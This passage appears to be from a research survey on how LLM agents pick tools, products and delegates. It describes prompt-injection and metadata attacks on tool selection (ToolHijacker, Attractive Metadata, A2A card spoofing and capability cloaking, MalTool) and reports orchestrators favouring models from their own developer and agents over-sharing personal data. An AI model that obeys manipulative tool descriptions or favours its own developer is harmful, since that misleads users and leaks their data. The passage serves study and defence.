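Newer versions have since replaced the models in both experiments. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) ran a related experiment for *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* in August and September 2026, using GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They gave each model five tasks, such as sending an email or reporting a software fault, and offered it two, three or five tools that differed in only one piece of metadata. They balanced the order of the tools.

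Changes to a tool's parameters, the fields the model fills in when it calls the tool, had the largest and most consistent effects. In a choice between two email tools, where each would get 50% of calls by chance, renaming one tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut its share to between 1 and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it "receiver" left its share at 35 to 51%. Among statistically significant effects, the median parameter change multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by about 46, compared with about 4 for a change to the server's name. Models also tended to call tools whose descriptions explained the parameters.

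Blankenstein and colleagues found that parameters mattered least, but they scrambled only each field's description and left its name intact. Field names may account for some of the choices that the study's seven features could not explain. This could matter in practice, because tools that do the same job often have different parameters. Li and colleagues found 169 listings named "send_email" with 78 different sets of parameters between them.

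Some of these choices are reasonable rather than biased. A field called "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, so a model with only an email address has some reason to avoid it. When a request asked for a copy to go to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. But when tools differed only in name, the models often chose the one listed first, and in several of these comparisons Qwen's choices depended entirely on list order.

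Models of 2026 are still sensitive to order and wording, but it is harder to say whether this sensitivity has weakened. Li and colleagues created tools for their experiment and did not retest the 10 groups of real tools, so their results do not include a bias score comparable with the older ones. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum. Models might choose differently with more reasoning, but the result for o4-mini is a reason not to assume that they would choose better.

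### Order, badges and small advantages in a mock shop

Shopping experiments can compare a model's biases with the effects of price and ratings, which buyers care about. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent looks at the page and buys one item for a customer who has stated no requirements. The researchers shuffled the positions, assigned badges at random and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, with 500 arrangements for each of eight kinds of product.

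Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products in the top row. Within a row, GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column, Claude towards the middle two and Gemini towards the right. When the products were identical, Claude had an estimated 77% chance of picking one from the top row. This figure also supports the position bonuses in Affonso's simulated market. A seller that moved up a row could keep its share of purchases while roughly doubling its price with Claude or GPT-4.1, or raising it by about 17% with Gemini.

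An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20 and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9%. Agents also favored products in certain positions on the page. Telling them to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when the products arrived as a text list. It was also unstable, switching from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. A shop therefore keeps considerable power over what agents buy through its layout and its own endorsements, even if agents discount paid advertising.

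The models often failed to choose a product that was only slightly better than its rivals. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher than those of otherwise identical products, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7% and GPT-4.1 about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. The models made fewer errors when the difference was larger. The newest models tested almost always obeyed an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand.

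The data also help show whether early leads grow. In the model that Allouah and colleagues fitted, a product's odds of being chosen are proportional to its number of reviews raised to the power of 0.42 for Claude, 0.50 for Gemini and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. All three powers are below one, so if products gain reviews in proportion to their sales, review counts alone would gradually narrow a lead. But if the shop always puts the product with more reviews in the upper row, the fitted figures imply that the leader of two equally good products would settle at about 89% of Claude's purchases.

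Sellers can adapt their listings to these habits. The researchers gave a second model the sales shares of all eight products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. That product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. Only one seller rewrote its listing each time, so the experiment did not test what happens when all of them do.

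### Putting a price on a sentence

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) show a model two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, and add one sentence to the description of one pair. GPT-4o always chose that pair when the sentence called it a best-seller with over 10,000 customers, and nearly always chose it when the sentence was a bland factual one. Choice rates this close to 100% are a poor way to compare the strength of the two sentences, so the paper measures strength in money instead.

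The researchers then raise the price of the pair with the added sentence in steps, up to 26% above its rival's, to find the premium at which the model chooses it only half the time. That premium was about 2% for the bland sentence and 12.9% for the best-seller claim, or about $17 on headphones costing $130. In each test, the researchers balance which pair carries the sentence and which appears first.

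| Sentence added to the headphones | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Top best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0% or less | 0% |
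| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0% |

A model that accepts a high premium may be rational, because if 10,000 people really did choose the headphones, that is some evidence of quality. The last row is better evidence of bias, because "9 out of 10 keep it" and "1 out of 10 returns it" state the same fact. GPT-4o accepted a premium of 22.3% for the positive version, while Llama-3.3-70B showed no preference. GPT-4o also took relevance into account, accepting a premium of only about 2% for a coffee machine recommended by audio experts.

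Under a simple model of choice, the premium a model accepts for a sentence equals the sentence's influence divided by the model's sensitivity to price. A model half as sensitive to price therefore accepts twice the premium for the same influence, so the figures do not rank models by gullibility. Claude Sonnet's low figures partly reflect a strong reaction to price. At the other extreme, Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than twice the price. However, it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the gap was 10%, so it was barely taking price into account.

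The experiment compared only two products at a time, with six pairs in each of two categories. The premium for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs. Buecheler and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the sentences more than the exact percentages. They also measured the value of list order by the same method. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% with the price-sensitive models and 14% with GPT-4o mini. Agents in simulated markets also favour the first option, tending to accept the first proposal they receive.

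### Delegating to models from the same developer

An orchestrator can favour models from its own developer, as well as the first tool in a list. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models from seven developers long tasks and a tool for handing parts of the work to any of the other ten. It compared how often each model chose another from its own developer with the rate expected if it chose at random, which is (k − 1)/10 for a developer with k of the 11 models.

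GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models at 3.65 times the expected rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.85 times), DeepSeek-V4-Flash (1.53) and Gemini-3-Flash (1.48) also favored other models from their own developers. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose other Google models at 0.70 times the expected rate.

GPT-5.5's ratio of 3.65 is based on only 52 delegations. For a developer with two models in the pool, the expected rate is one in ten, so that ratio would mean 19 of the 52 delegations instead of about five. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap if the 52 decisions were independent. But an orchestrator could delegate up to ten times within a task, so the 52 delegations may reflect far fewer separate decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio is based on only 27 delegations.

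The expected rate also doesn't account for quality. If the other OpenAI models were the best available for the work that GPT-5.5 handed over, choosing them often would be good judgement. Orchestrators from other developers sent a disproportionate share of their work to Anthropic's and Google's models, which is some evidence against quality being the full explanation, but they may have been handing over different kinds of work. A better test would give every orchestrator the same subtask and swap the names attached to the candidates. If GPT-5.5 switched to a different model because it now had the OpenAI label, quality could not explain the choice.

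Gao and colleagues ranked the candidate models by their success on earlier tasks that needed the same skill, and found that orchestrators usually delegated to a model other than the top-ranked one. When orchestrators saw only the models' names, they chose the top-ranked model in 14.2% of delegations, little better than the roughly 10% expected from random choice. The rate rose to 29.5% when they could look up performance statistics, but fell to 7.5% when the researchers put a hand-written profile of each model into the instructions. The rankings are rough, and one of Claude Opus 4.7's skill scores is based on only 11 tasks. Better choices did not measurably improve the final results, perhaps because orchestrators delegated too rarely to affect them.

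### Is an even split the right standard?

An even split is a fair standard only if the options are equally good. Blankenstein and colleagues grouped tools that could answer the same requests, but those tools may still differ in speed, accuracy or reliability. A model may also have learned about a tool's well-deserved reputation from its training data. One weather tool still got few calls after the researchers introduced the random draw, and they suggest that the model may have had trouble using it. If that tool was harder to use, avoiding it was partly sound judgement, but it still raised the tool-bias scores.

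The objection does not affect the results on position, because rotating a list does not change the tools on it. Nor does it affect the results of Faghih and colleagues, who used the same tool for both options in each pair. Where researchers knew which option was better, the models' preferences followed quality only loosely. The models met explicit requirements but often missed a slightly better rating, and orchestrators usually passed over the candidate with the best record. Wording and order will therefore determine many choices between close substitutes, which open registries tend to contain.

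An even split is bad for users when one tool is known to be better. Suppose one of five tools answers correctly 95% of the time and the others 90%. Always using the best tool gives 95%, while drawing at random gives 91%. The formula can allow for this by replacing 1/K with the share each tool deserves, but someone must decide those shares. Users would want the best tool to get every call. The other four providers could object that a five-point lead over 100 test calls each may well be luck, and that if their tools get no more calls, there will be no new data to check it. So there is a case for sending most calls to the apparent leader and some to the rest, with the proportion depending on how certain the lead is.

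Users may also want the same tool every time, so that results stay comparable and only one provider receives their data. Choosing a tool at random for every call prevents this, but software can instead choose at random once per user and keep the result, which still divides users evenly among the providers. However, a user assigned a poor tool then keeps it until the software chooses again. A biased model does not reliably offer consistency either. If it favours the first tool listed, it will switch whenever a different tool is listed first, and an update can reverse its preferences.

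Much of this dispute disappears under the weaker standard that a choice should not change when only irrelevant things change, such as the order of the list or an unsupported boast. Researchers can test this without knowing which tool is best, and the models clearly fail. But a model could pass and still send every call to the same one of five identical tools, whatever their order or wording, leaving the other four providers with nothing. Only a comparison with an even split would reveal this.

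## Experiments on manipulating an agent's choice

In the experiments so far, a boast or a badge could get a tool called more often, but the tools weren't built to do harm. An attacker can use the same methods. A provider's description is both an advertisement and input to the model, which may treat text meant only to inform it as instructions.

A malicious tool can therefore cause harm even if the agent never calls it. *MindGuard* (2025) considers an attacker who runs one of the MCP servers connected to an agent and controls that server's tool descriptions but nothing on other servers. A malicious description can cause the model to call a legitimate tool for something the user didn't request, or to call the right tool with the wrong values. In the Lisbon example, suppose the agent also has a currency converter from a malicious publisher. The agent never calls the converter, but the converter's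 description is in its context and causes it to send the booking confirmation to an extra address, using a legitimate email tool that works correctly.

Most experiments study a simpler goal, which is to get the malicious tool chosen.

### Reaching the shortlist and winning the choice

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan et al., 2025) presents an attack called ToolHijacker. The attacker picks a kind of request, such as questions about the weather, and publishes one tool with a name and description meant to make the agent choose it for those requests. The attacker cannot see the other tools in the catalogue or the users' wording. They also cannot see the search system or the model, or send either one test queries, so they develop the description using their own imitation of the whole system.

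The attack succeeds when the model names the malicious tool as the one to use. The researchers tested seven kinds of request on each of two catalogues, one with 199 tools and one with 9,650, and wrote 100 versions of each request.

A malicious tool has to get onto the shortlist, here the five tools whose descriptions are most similar to the request, and the model then has to choose it. A description that doesn't match the request never reaches the model, however persuasive it is, and matching alone leaves the tool competing with several legitimate tools that also match. ToolHijacker's descriptions have one part for getting shortlisted and another for getting chosen. The researchers tested the two parts separately on one kind of request, with GPT-4o choosing the tool.

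| The description contains | Reached the shortlist | Chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Only the part aimed at search | 100% | 5% |
| Only the part aimed at the model | 65% | 63% |

In the last row, the model chose the tool almost every time search retrieved it, so the search step was the only real obstacle. Five cruder types of hand-written injection succeeded against GPT-4o in only 0.4 to 32% of cases, mainly because search seldom retrieved descriptions that had so little to do with the request. An agent with few tools, whose software copies every description into the context, would not have this accidental protection.

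The full attack succeeded in 70 to 100% of cases across eight models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o. More capable models were not necessarily safer. The attack was least successful against Claude 3 Haiku, at 70 to 83% depending on the catalogue and the version of the attack, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the malicious tool 88 to 93% of the time.

The defences did little to stop ToolHijacker. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, but the attack still succeeded in at least 87% of cases. Of three automatic detectors, the best caught three of seven malicious descriptions in the small catalogue. In the large catalogue, it caught at most two of seven and flagged about 290 harmless tools. These defences look for text that seems out of place, but ToolHijacker's descriptions stay on topic.

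### Metadata that only has to be attractive

In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) used malicious tools with valid names, descriptions and parameters that make the tool look useful but contain no instruction to the model. The attacker can publish a tool on a marketplace but can't see the agent's instructions or its model's internals. A language model drafts the metadata and improves it over several rounds, keeping the versions that agents choose most often in a simulation.

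The researchers tested four models in ten simulated settings, including IT operations and portfolio management. The attacker knows the agent's field and tools in the targeted version of the attack, but neither in the untargeted version. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the malicious tool. This standard is probably easier to meet than ToolHijacker's, which requires the model to choose the malicious tool over all others, because these agents work through several subtasks and can call the malicious tool alongside the proper ones.

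| Model | Targeted | Untargeted | Untargeted, with rules against suspicious tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 23.1% | 11.2% |

The paper's headline range of 81 to 95% covers only the targeted attack. The untargeted figures seem more realistic for an open registry, where someone who publishes a tool doesn't know which agents will find it. But the publisher of a flight-search tool at least knows that those agents will be booking travel, so the true rate for such a tool could be anywhere between the untargeted and targeted figures.

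The attack also needs little sophistication. When the researchers prompted a model to write the metadata without the rounds of improvement, the targeted attack still succeeded 72 to 90% of the time. The extra rounds added only 4 to 12 percentage points. An explicit instruction made a large difference when the attacker knew little. Adding one to the attractive metadata raised the untargeted success rate to at least 97% for every model, so these models were more vulnerable to explicit instructions than to persuasion.

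One of the two defences that Mo and colleagues describe as nearly useless did reduce some attacks. It adds rules to the agent's instructions telling it to reject suspicious tools. It hardly affected the targeted attack, but it cut the untargeted attack's success rate by about 20 points for Gemma and Llama and by half for GPT-4o mini. The description fits the other defence, which rewrites the user's request to remove injected content. That changed success rates by about five points at most, and sometimes raised them, which is unsurprising because the problem is in the tool's description, not the request. Connecting the agents through MCP helped a little, but the targeted attack still succeeded at least 81% of the time.

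### Copied cards and hidden abilities

An agent's choice of which agent to delegate to is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) built travel, healthcare and finance systems from the A2A project's official sample code, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of their six attacks exploit the agent card, and the other four exploit how tasks and files are handled once agents are working together.

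In card spoofing, the attacker publishes near-copies of a legitimate agent's card to divert its tasks. Each test mixed one genuine card with ten altered ones, and the attack counted as a success if the system failed to identify the genuine card. The attack succeeded in about 82% of trials, averaged over five models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 4.

Picking one of the eleven cards at random would fail 91% of the time, so the models identified the genuine card about twice as often as chance would (18% versus 9%). The failure rate depends on the number of copies, since a random guess would fail only half the time with a single copy. It is not obvious how the models could have done much better. If two cards differ only in name and network address, a model that has never dealt with either agent cannot tell which is the original. A verified signature or a list of known addresses would identify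 it, but a more capable model might not.

In capability cloaking, the attacker's agent has a harmless-looking card but also has abilities that aren't listed on it. The attack succeeded in every trial, meaning that the rest of the system never detected the hidden abilities. The systems' scores on ordinary tasks also fell, for example from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare. A2A hides the inner workings of remote agents by design, and the sample systems evidently had no effective way to compare an agent's behaviour with its card, so the 100% success rate doesn't show that a description misled a model. Commercial systems may check for such a mismatch. Li, Chu and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filter intended for production use, but only against the four attacks that don't involve the card.

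### Ten kinds of manipulation, and how well models detect them

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort manipulated agent cards into ten classes by the publisher's goal. They expect eight of the ten to carry over directly to MCP tools. To test detection, they took 60 harmless cards from the public internet and made ten altered versions of each, one per class. They asked nine models to act as judges and label each card benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge is separate from the orchestrator and has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can only cause a wrong verdict.

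The table gives the share of altered cards that the judges caught. The medians come from the study's results for each judge.

| Purpose | Class | What the card contains | GPT-5.5 | Median of nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence selection | Indirect injection | Instructions to the orchestrator | 100% | 97% |
| Influence selection | Ranking manipulation | Exaggerated or unsupported claims | 100% | 62% |
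| Influence selection | Evaluator manipulation | Text aimed at the automated checker | 97% | 77% |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | Skills that differ from what the agent does | 98% | 83% |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill chaining | Skills that are harmless alone but not together | 98% | 80% |
| Misrepresent abilities | Out-of-context skills | Skills that don't fit the stated purpose | 95% | 95% |
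| Evade checks | URL pivot | A misleading address | 93% | 92% |
| Evade checks | Unicode tricks | Disguised characters | 100% | 83% |
| Evade checks | Context pollution | Large amounts of irrelevant text | 92% | 82% |
| Evade checks | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory information | 97% | 78% |

GPT-5.5, the best judge, caught 97.0% of the altered cards overall (its recall) and wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards (a false-positive rate of 1.7%). With so few unaltered cards, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Recall also counts some mislabeled cards as caught, such as a merely suspicious card labeled malicious. GPT-5.5 gave exactly the right label to only 76% of the altered cards.

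For a second benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 cards from scratch, covering the same ten classes. The nine judges caught between 25.8% (Mistral Nemo, a small open model) and 92.3% (GPT-5.5) of them. Every card is manipulative, so a judge that called everything malicious would score 100%. The results show how much judges differ given the same cards and instructions, but not which judges would be usable in practice.

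The study measures whether a judge notices a manipulated card, not whether the card would have changed an orchestrator's choice, so some of the cards that judges missed may have had no effect. It also doesn't test attackers who revise a card after seeing how a particular judge responds. ToolHijacker shows how much an attacker can gain by testing against an imitation of the target, so detection rates could be lower if an attacker first tested cards against an imitation of the judge.

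### Where marketing becomes manipulation

Ranking manipulation was the hardest class for the median judge, and it resembles the way companies have always described their products. A flight-search tool's claim to have the widest coverage in Europe reads the same whether it is true or false, so no judge can tell which it is from the card alone.

A judge can flag claims that lack evidence, but many true claims also lack it, because an agent card has no field for independent test results. A strict judge would therefore penalise honest providers for describing real strengths, and a lenient one would let exaggeration through. The two annotators who labelled the public cards also had trouble with this distinction, and all their disagreements were over whether a card was harmless or suspicious.

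Plain marketing can distort an agent's choice as much as some deliberate attacks do, so it doesn't help to define manipulation by its effect on the agent. In an experiment by Faghih and colleagues, ordinary sales talk skewed choices between identical tools. Mo and colleagues found that common words of praise attracted agents in many fields.

Instructions to the model seem a clearer sign of manipulation, and judges catch nearly all the explicit ones, but honest tool descriptions also often tell the model when to use the tool. "Use this for flights within Europe" helps the agent, while a demand to use the tool for every request does not. The difference is whether the instruction serves the user's task, and a judge that sees only the card has no information about that task.

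### After the tool is chosen

A tool selected through manipulation may still do its job properly and leave the user unharmed. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separates three conditions for a successful attack: a user installs the tool, an agent selects it, and its code does something harmful. The paper lists 13 harmful behaviours, including copying private files, deleting an agent's memory and using the computer's processing power for the attacker. A tool installed on the user's machine inherits the agent's access to files there, so it can reach saved passwords the agent never sent it.

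Hu and colleagues used coding models to write malicious tools automatically. With commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, each working tool cost about one to three cents on average. Existing scanners missed many of these tools and flagged many harmless ones. If harmful code is this cheap to produce, getting it installed and chosen is the harder part for an attacker, so weaknesses in how agents choose tools become more serious.

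A remote tool, such as a flight-search service that runs on its provider's computers, receives only what the agent sends, so it can't search the traveller's files. However, only the provider can inspect its code, and the agent may send it a passport number as an ordinary part of the booking.

### What is known about newer models

The success rates of ToolHijacker and the Attractive Metadata Attack are historical, since newer versions have replaced the models in both studies. The evidence on 2026 models is less direct. When researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether cards were manipulative, both models recognised the explicit instructions in all 60 real cards altered to include them. A model booking a flight may read the descriptions less critically, and even if it notices a manipulative sentence, that sentence may still affect its choice.

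Li, Qiao and Gao found that small differences in metadata still determined the choices of 2026 models, even when nobody was attacking them. This suggests that the effectiveness of blunt instructions has probably fallen more than that of attractive wording. Repeating the Attractive Metadata Attack on current models, with and without the explicit instruction, would test this by showing which success rate had fallen further.

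Newer benchmarks also measure consequences more directly. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) runs tasks in matched pairs with the same model, tools and connections, so any difference in the outcome comes from the material an outside participant controls. It also describes AIP-Bench, which tested commercial agent platforms and demonstrated a multi-stage payment hijacking, a result much closer to real harm than a model naming the wrong tool. The consequences of the hijacking could be verified outside the platform.

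Researchers have tested defences less often than attacks. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, identified 44 works devoted mainly to evaluation. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also tested a defence.

### What the success rates leave out

A success rate of 96% does not mean that 96% of users are at risk. The chance that a malicious tool harms a given user is roughly

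chance that the tool is available to the agent × chance that the agent chooses it × chance that it then does harm

ToolHijacker and the Attractive Metadata Attack measure how often an agent selects a malicious tool that the researchers have already placed in its catalogue. If the tool reached only one in 1,000 of the agents that could use it, fewer than one in 1,000 would call it, even with a 96% chance of selection. A person who installs each tool by hand may never come across the malicious one, or may distrust its publisher. But an agent that searches an open registry in the middle of a task skips the installation step, so the attacker only has to get the tool listed and retrieved.

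Competition would also change the figures. In the main ToolHijacker tests, a single optimised description competed with unoptimised ones. If ten attackers targeted the same request, each would win at most 10% of the choices on average. Each would profit less, but users would be no safer, since it doesn't matter to them which malicious tool is chosen. Honest providers might also win back some of the calls by optimising their own descriptions.

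The ToolHijacker tests also required the model to choose exactly one tool. A real agent could decline to use any of them, ask the user, or try another tool if the result looked wrong.

Many agents ask the user for permission before certain actions, but the selection tests did not include this step. *MindGuard* assumes that permission systems would readily catch a malicious tool attempting a high-risk operation, so it concentrates on descriptions that misdirect legitimate tools. The assumption is reasonable when the request is plainly odd, such as a weather tool asking to delete files. It is weaker when a flight-search tool asks for a passport number, because the traveller expects that request and will probably approve it. If the currency converter's description has misdirected the booking confirmation, the permission prompt will name the email tool, which the traveller has good reason to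 trust.

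## Experiments on personal data and memory

Much of what an agent sends to a tool is never shown to the user, because the model fills in the tool's fields itself, using the user's message and whatever the agent has stored about the user. The stored information also creates a risk even if none of it leaves the agent, because it can change how the agent carries out unrelated tasks.

### What a booking needs

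The data a provider needs depends on what its tool is doing at that moment. For the trip from Lisbon to Copenhagen, a sensible division of the data might look like this.

| Information | To search for flights | To book the chosen flight |
|---|---|---|
| Route and dates | needed | needed |
| Price limit | useful | not needed |
| Passenger's name | not needed | needed |
| Passport number | not needed | only if the airline requires it |
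| Phone number | not needed | useful for alerts, so ask first |
| Use of a wheelchair | only if it rules out some flights | needed if the traveller wants assistance |
| Reason for the trip | not needed | not needed |

The price limit is a borderline case. The tool can use it to filter fares, but the agent could filter them itself after receiving the results, and from the limit the provider would learn how much the traveller is willing to pay. Comparing tools exposes the data to more providers. If the agent queries all five flight-search tools and books through one, the other four keep whatever the queries contained.

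Some tools have loosely defined text fields, such as "notes" or "context", that make over-sharing easy because a model can put almost anything in them. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a count of 2,344 tool specifications from OpenAI's GPT ecosystem, 36.9% of which had at least one such field. Li, Qiao and Gao found that models also favour a tool with a field for a detail in the request, so extra fields may bring a provider more calls as well as more data.

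### What agents send by default

For *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) wrote 20 everyday requests containing personal information, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office or emailing a manager to ask for a day off. For each request, they marked which personal details the weather, calendar, search, email or maps tool needed. They ran three models from 2024 on all 20 requests, first with ordinary instructions and then with an instruction, with concrete examples, to minimise personal data.

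| Model | Calls with unnecessary data, default | Same, with privacy instruction | Unnecessary details sent, default | Same, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% | 40.9% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% | 34.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

The first two columns count a call if it contains even one unnecessary detail. The last two count individual details and look milder because, even by default, the models left out around 60% of the unnecessary details they could have sent. The unnecessary details they did send were often sensitive. All three models told the manager about "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs", and one sent an accountant the user's social security number and income.

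The privacy instruction more than halved GPT-4o's rate but hardly affected Llama's. The samples are small, and Llama's two percentages match 17 and 16 calls out of 21. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the effect varies between models than of how much it varies.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Personal data leaked in five kinds of task whatever the instruction, including searches about addiction and directions from home to a rehabilitation clinic. In these tasks, the sensitive detail is hard to separate from the request. A search for an addiction support group has to mention addiction, and a maps tool can't give directions without a destination. All three models also titled a calendar entry "Couples Counseling with Dr. Patricia Hoffman" where Li and Xu would have preferred "Appointment", but a user with several appointments that week might want the more specific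 title.

Their remedy is software that sits between the agent and the tool and rewrites each call. It scores a call's privacy cost as

the sum over all personal details of S × E × N

where S is the sensitivity of the detail from 1 to 4, E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement, and N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does. Suppose an agent asks an outside weather service about the full address of a cancer hospital. The hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. If the software changes the location to "New York, NY", the cost falls to 0 and the forecast is the same.

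Across 307 calls, rewriting reduced the total measured exposure of personal data by 81 to 92%, depending on the model. That figure counts only the details the software detected, and its basic version found fewer than half of the direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The software can also remove details that a tool needs. When Li and Xu ran 20 rewritten tasks against mock services, four failed, all because the software had removed an address that the maps tool needed. The software can remove less when an agent books a trip, because the airline needs the passenger's name.

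### What a series of calls gives away

The details an agent needs to share to complete its tasks can together form a profile of the user. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an observer could infer about a user from an agent's tool calls without seeing the conversation. They created 1,000 synthetic users with 17 attributes each, including citizenship, religious belief and name. For each user, an agent carried out one task in each of four areas (travel, health, shopping and career learning), calling real MCP tools from 25 servers. A second model then received a record of what the agent sent to the tools and what they returned, and had to guess every attribute.

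| What the observer sees | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| No calls | 17.97% |
| One server's calls within a task | 24.24% |
| All calls in one task | 26.25% |
| All calls in four tasks, linked to the same user | 32.77% |

These averages include four identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, which the observer almost never recovered (35 correct out of 16,000 attempts). Assuming that guessing without any calls recovered no identifiers, seeing one task's calls raised accuracy on the other 13 attributes from about 23% to about 34%. Accuracy reached 50% for religious belief and 58% for citizenship, though part of that would be good guessing.

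Most of the information was in the values the agent sent. An observer who saw only the tools' names and descriptions and the order of the calls reached 14.5% accuracy, lower than an observer who saw nothing. Adding the values raised accuracy to 27.7%, slightly higher than with the complete record. Over-sharing therefore matters more here than the choice of tool. But some values are necessary. An agent booking travel has to send at least a destination and a date, even if it withholds the budget.

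Splitting a task among several providers gives limited privacy protection. In a paired comparison, an observer of the whole task was only 3.1 percentage points better at inferring personal information than an observer of one server's part, and each added provider is another party that can make such inferences. Linking tasks over time revealed more, so a gateway that handles all of a user's calls is better placed to build a profile than any single tool. The logs that operators use to investigate mistakes create the same exposure.

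The levels may not apply to real people. The model that wrote each task had the user's complete profile and instructions to leave out identifiers and unrelated sensitive facts. Real requests might reflect a person's profile either more or less closely than these tasks do. The comparisons between observers should be more reliable because they use the same tasks.

### Keep, ask or hide

A privacy instruction relies on the model to withhold personal data. Fu and Fu's software, ArguShield, instead checks each value after the model drafts a tool call and before the tool receives it. It checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the tool is an appropriate recipient. It then sends the value (keep), holds it until the user approves (ask), or removes it (hide). In their hotel-booking example, ArguShield immediately sends the details the reservation needs, but holds or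 removes the name, phone number, passport number and address from the user's stored profile.

They tested it on 120 synthetic tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, with four 2026 models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. Half of the tasks were high-risk, meaning they set stricter limits on who should receive which data and why. An unauthorised release is a value that went to the tool without the user's knowledge when it should have been withheld or held for approval. The table shows averages across the four models.

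| Protection | Unauthorised release, standard tasks | Task success, standard tasks | Unauthorised release, high-risk tasks | Task success, high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction only | 4% | 75% | 4% | 69% |
| ArguShield, user approves every request | 9% | 97% | 6% | 97% |
| ArguShield, user refuses every request | 9% | 93% | 6% | 93% |

The newer models still over-share without a privacy instruction. When given one, they respond much more strongly than the three older models did, but they also leave out data that the task needs. Under the instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash released almost no data without authorisation but completed only about half of its tasks. The two experiments used different tasks and instructions, so the age of the models may not explain all of the difference.

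ArguShield interferes little with the task even if the user refuses every request, but it does demand the user's attention. On completed tasks, it asked the user to approve about a fifth of the values. Approving only the first request in each task gave the same success rate as approving all of them, which suggests that many of the requests were unnecessary. The approvals were simulated, and a real traveller who sees such requests several times a day may approve them out of habit, releasing data without much thought.

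The values that ArguShield still leaks are mostly minor. On standard tasks, it wrongly released 2% of the medical, financial and similarly serious values that it should have withheld, but 55% of the low-consequence ones, such as preferences and scheduling details. Ranking leaks by seriousness makes sense for a single call, but it is less reassuring over many calls, because an observer can build a profile from these minor details.

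The check on the recipient is vulnerable in an open ecosystem because it depends partly on the tool's purpose, which usually comes from the provider's own description. A provider that describes its flight search as a "complete travel identity service" might make a request for a passport number look appropriate. Fu and Fu tested over-sharing with ordinary tools, not with descriptions written to fool the check. Li and Xu anticipate a simple version of the problem, and their software flags any tool that declares all its fields necessary.

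### Harmless memories and weaker refusals

None of these checks affects how the agent uses stored information. A typical memory system saves notes from earlier conversations, finds the ones most similar to a new request, and adds them to the model's context. The model then uses these notes as background, whether or not they are relevant to the request.

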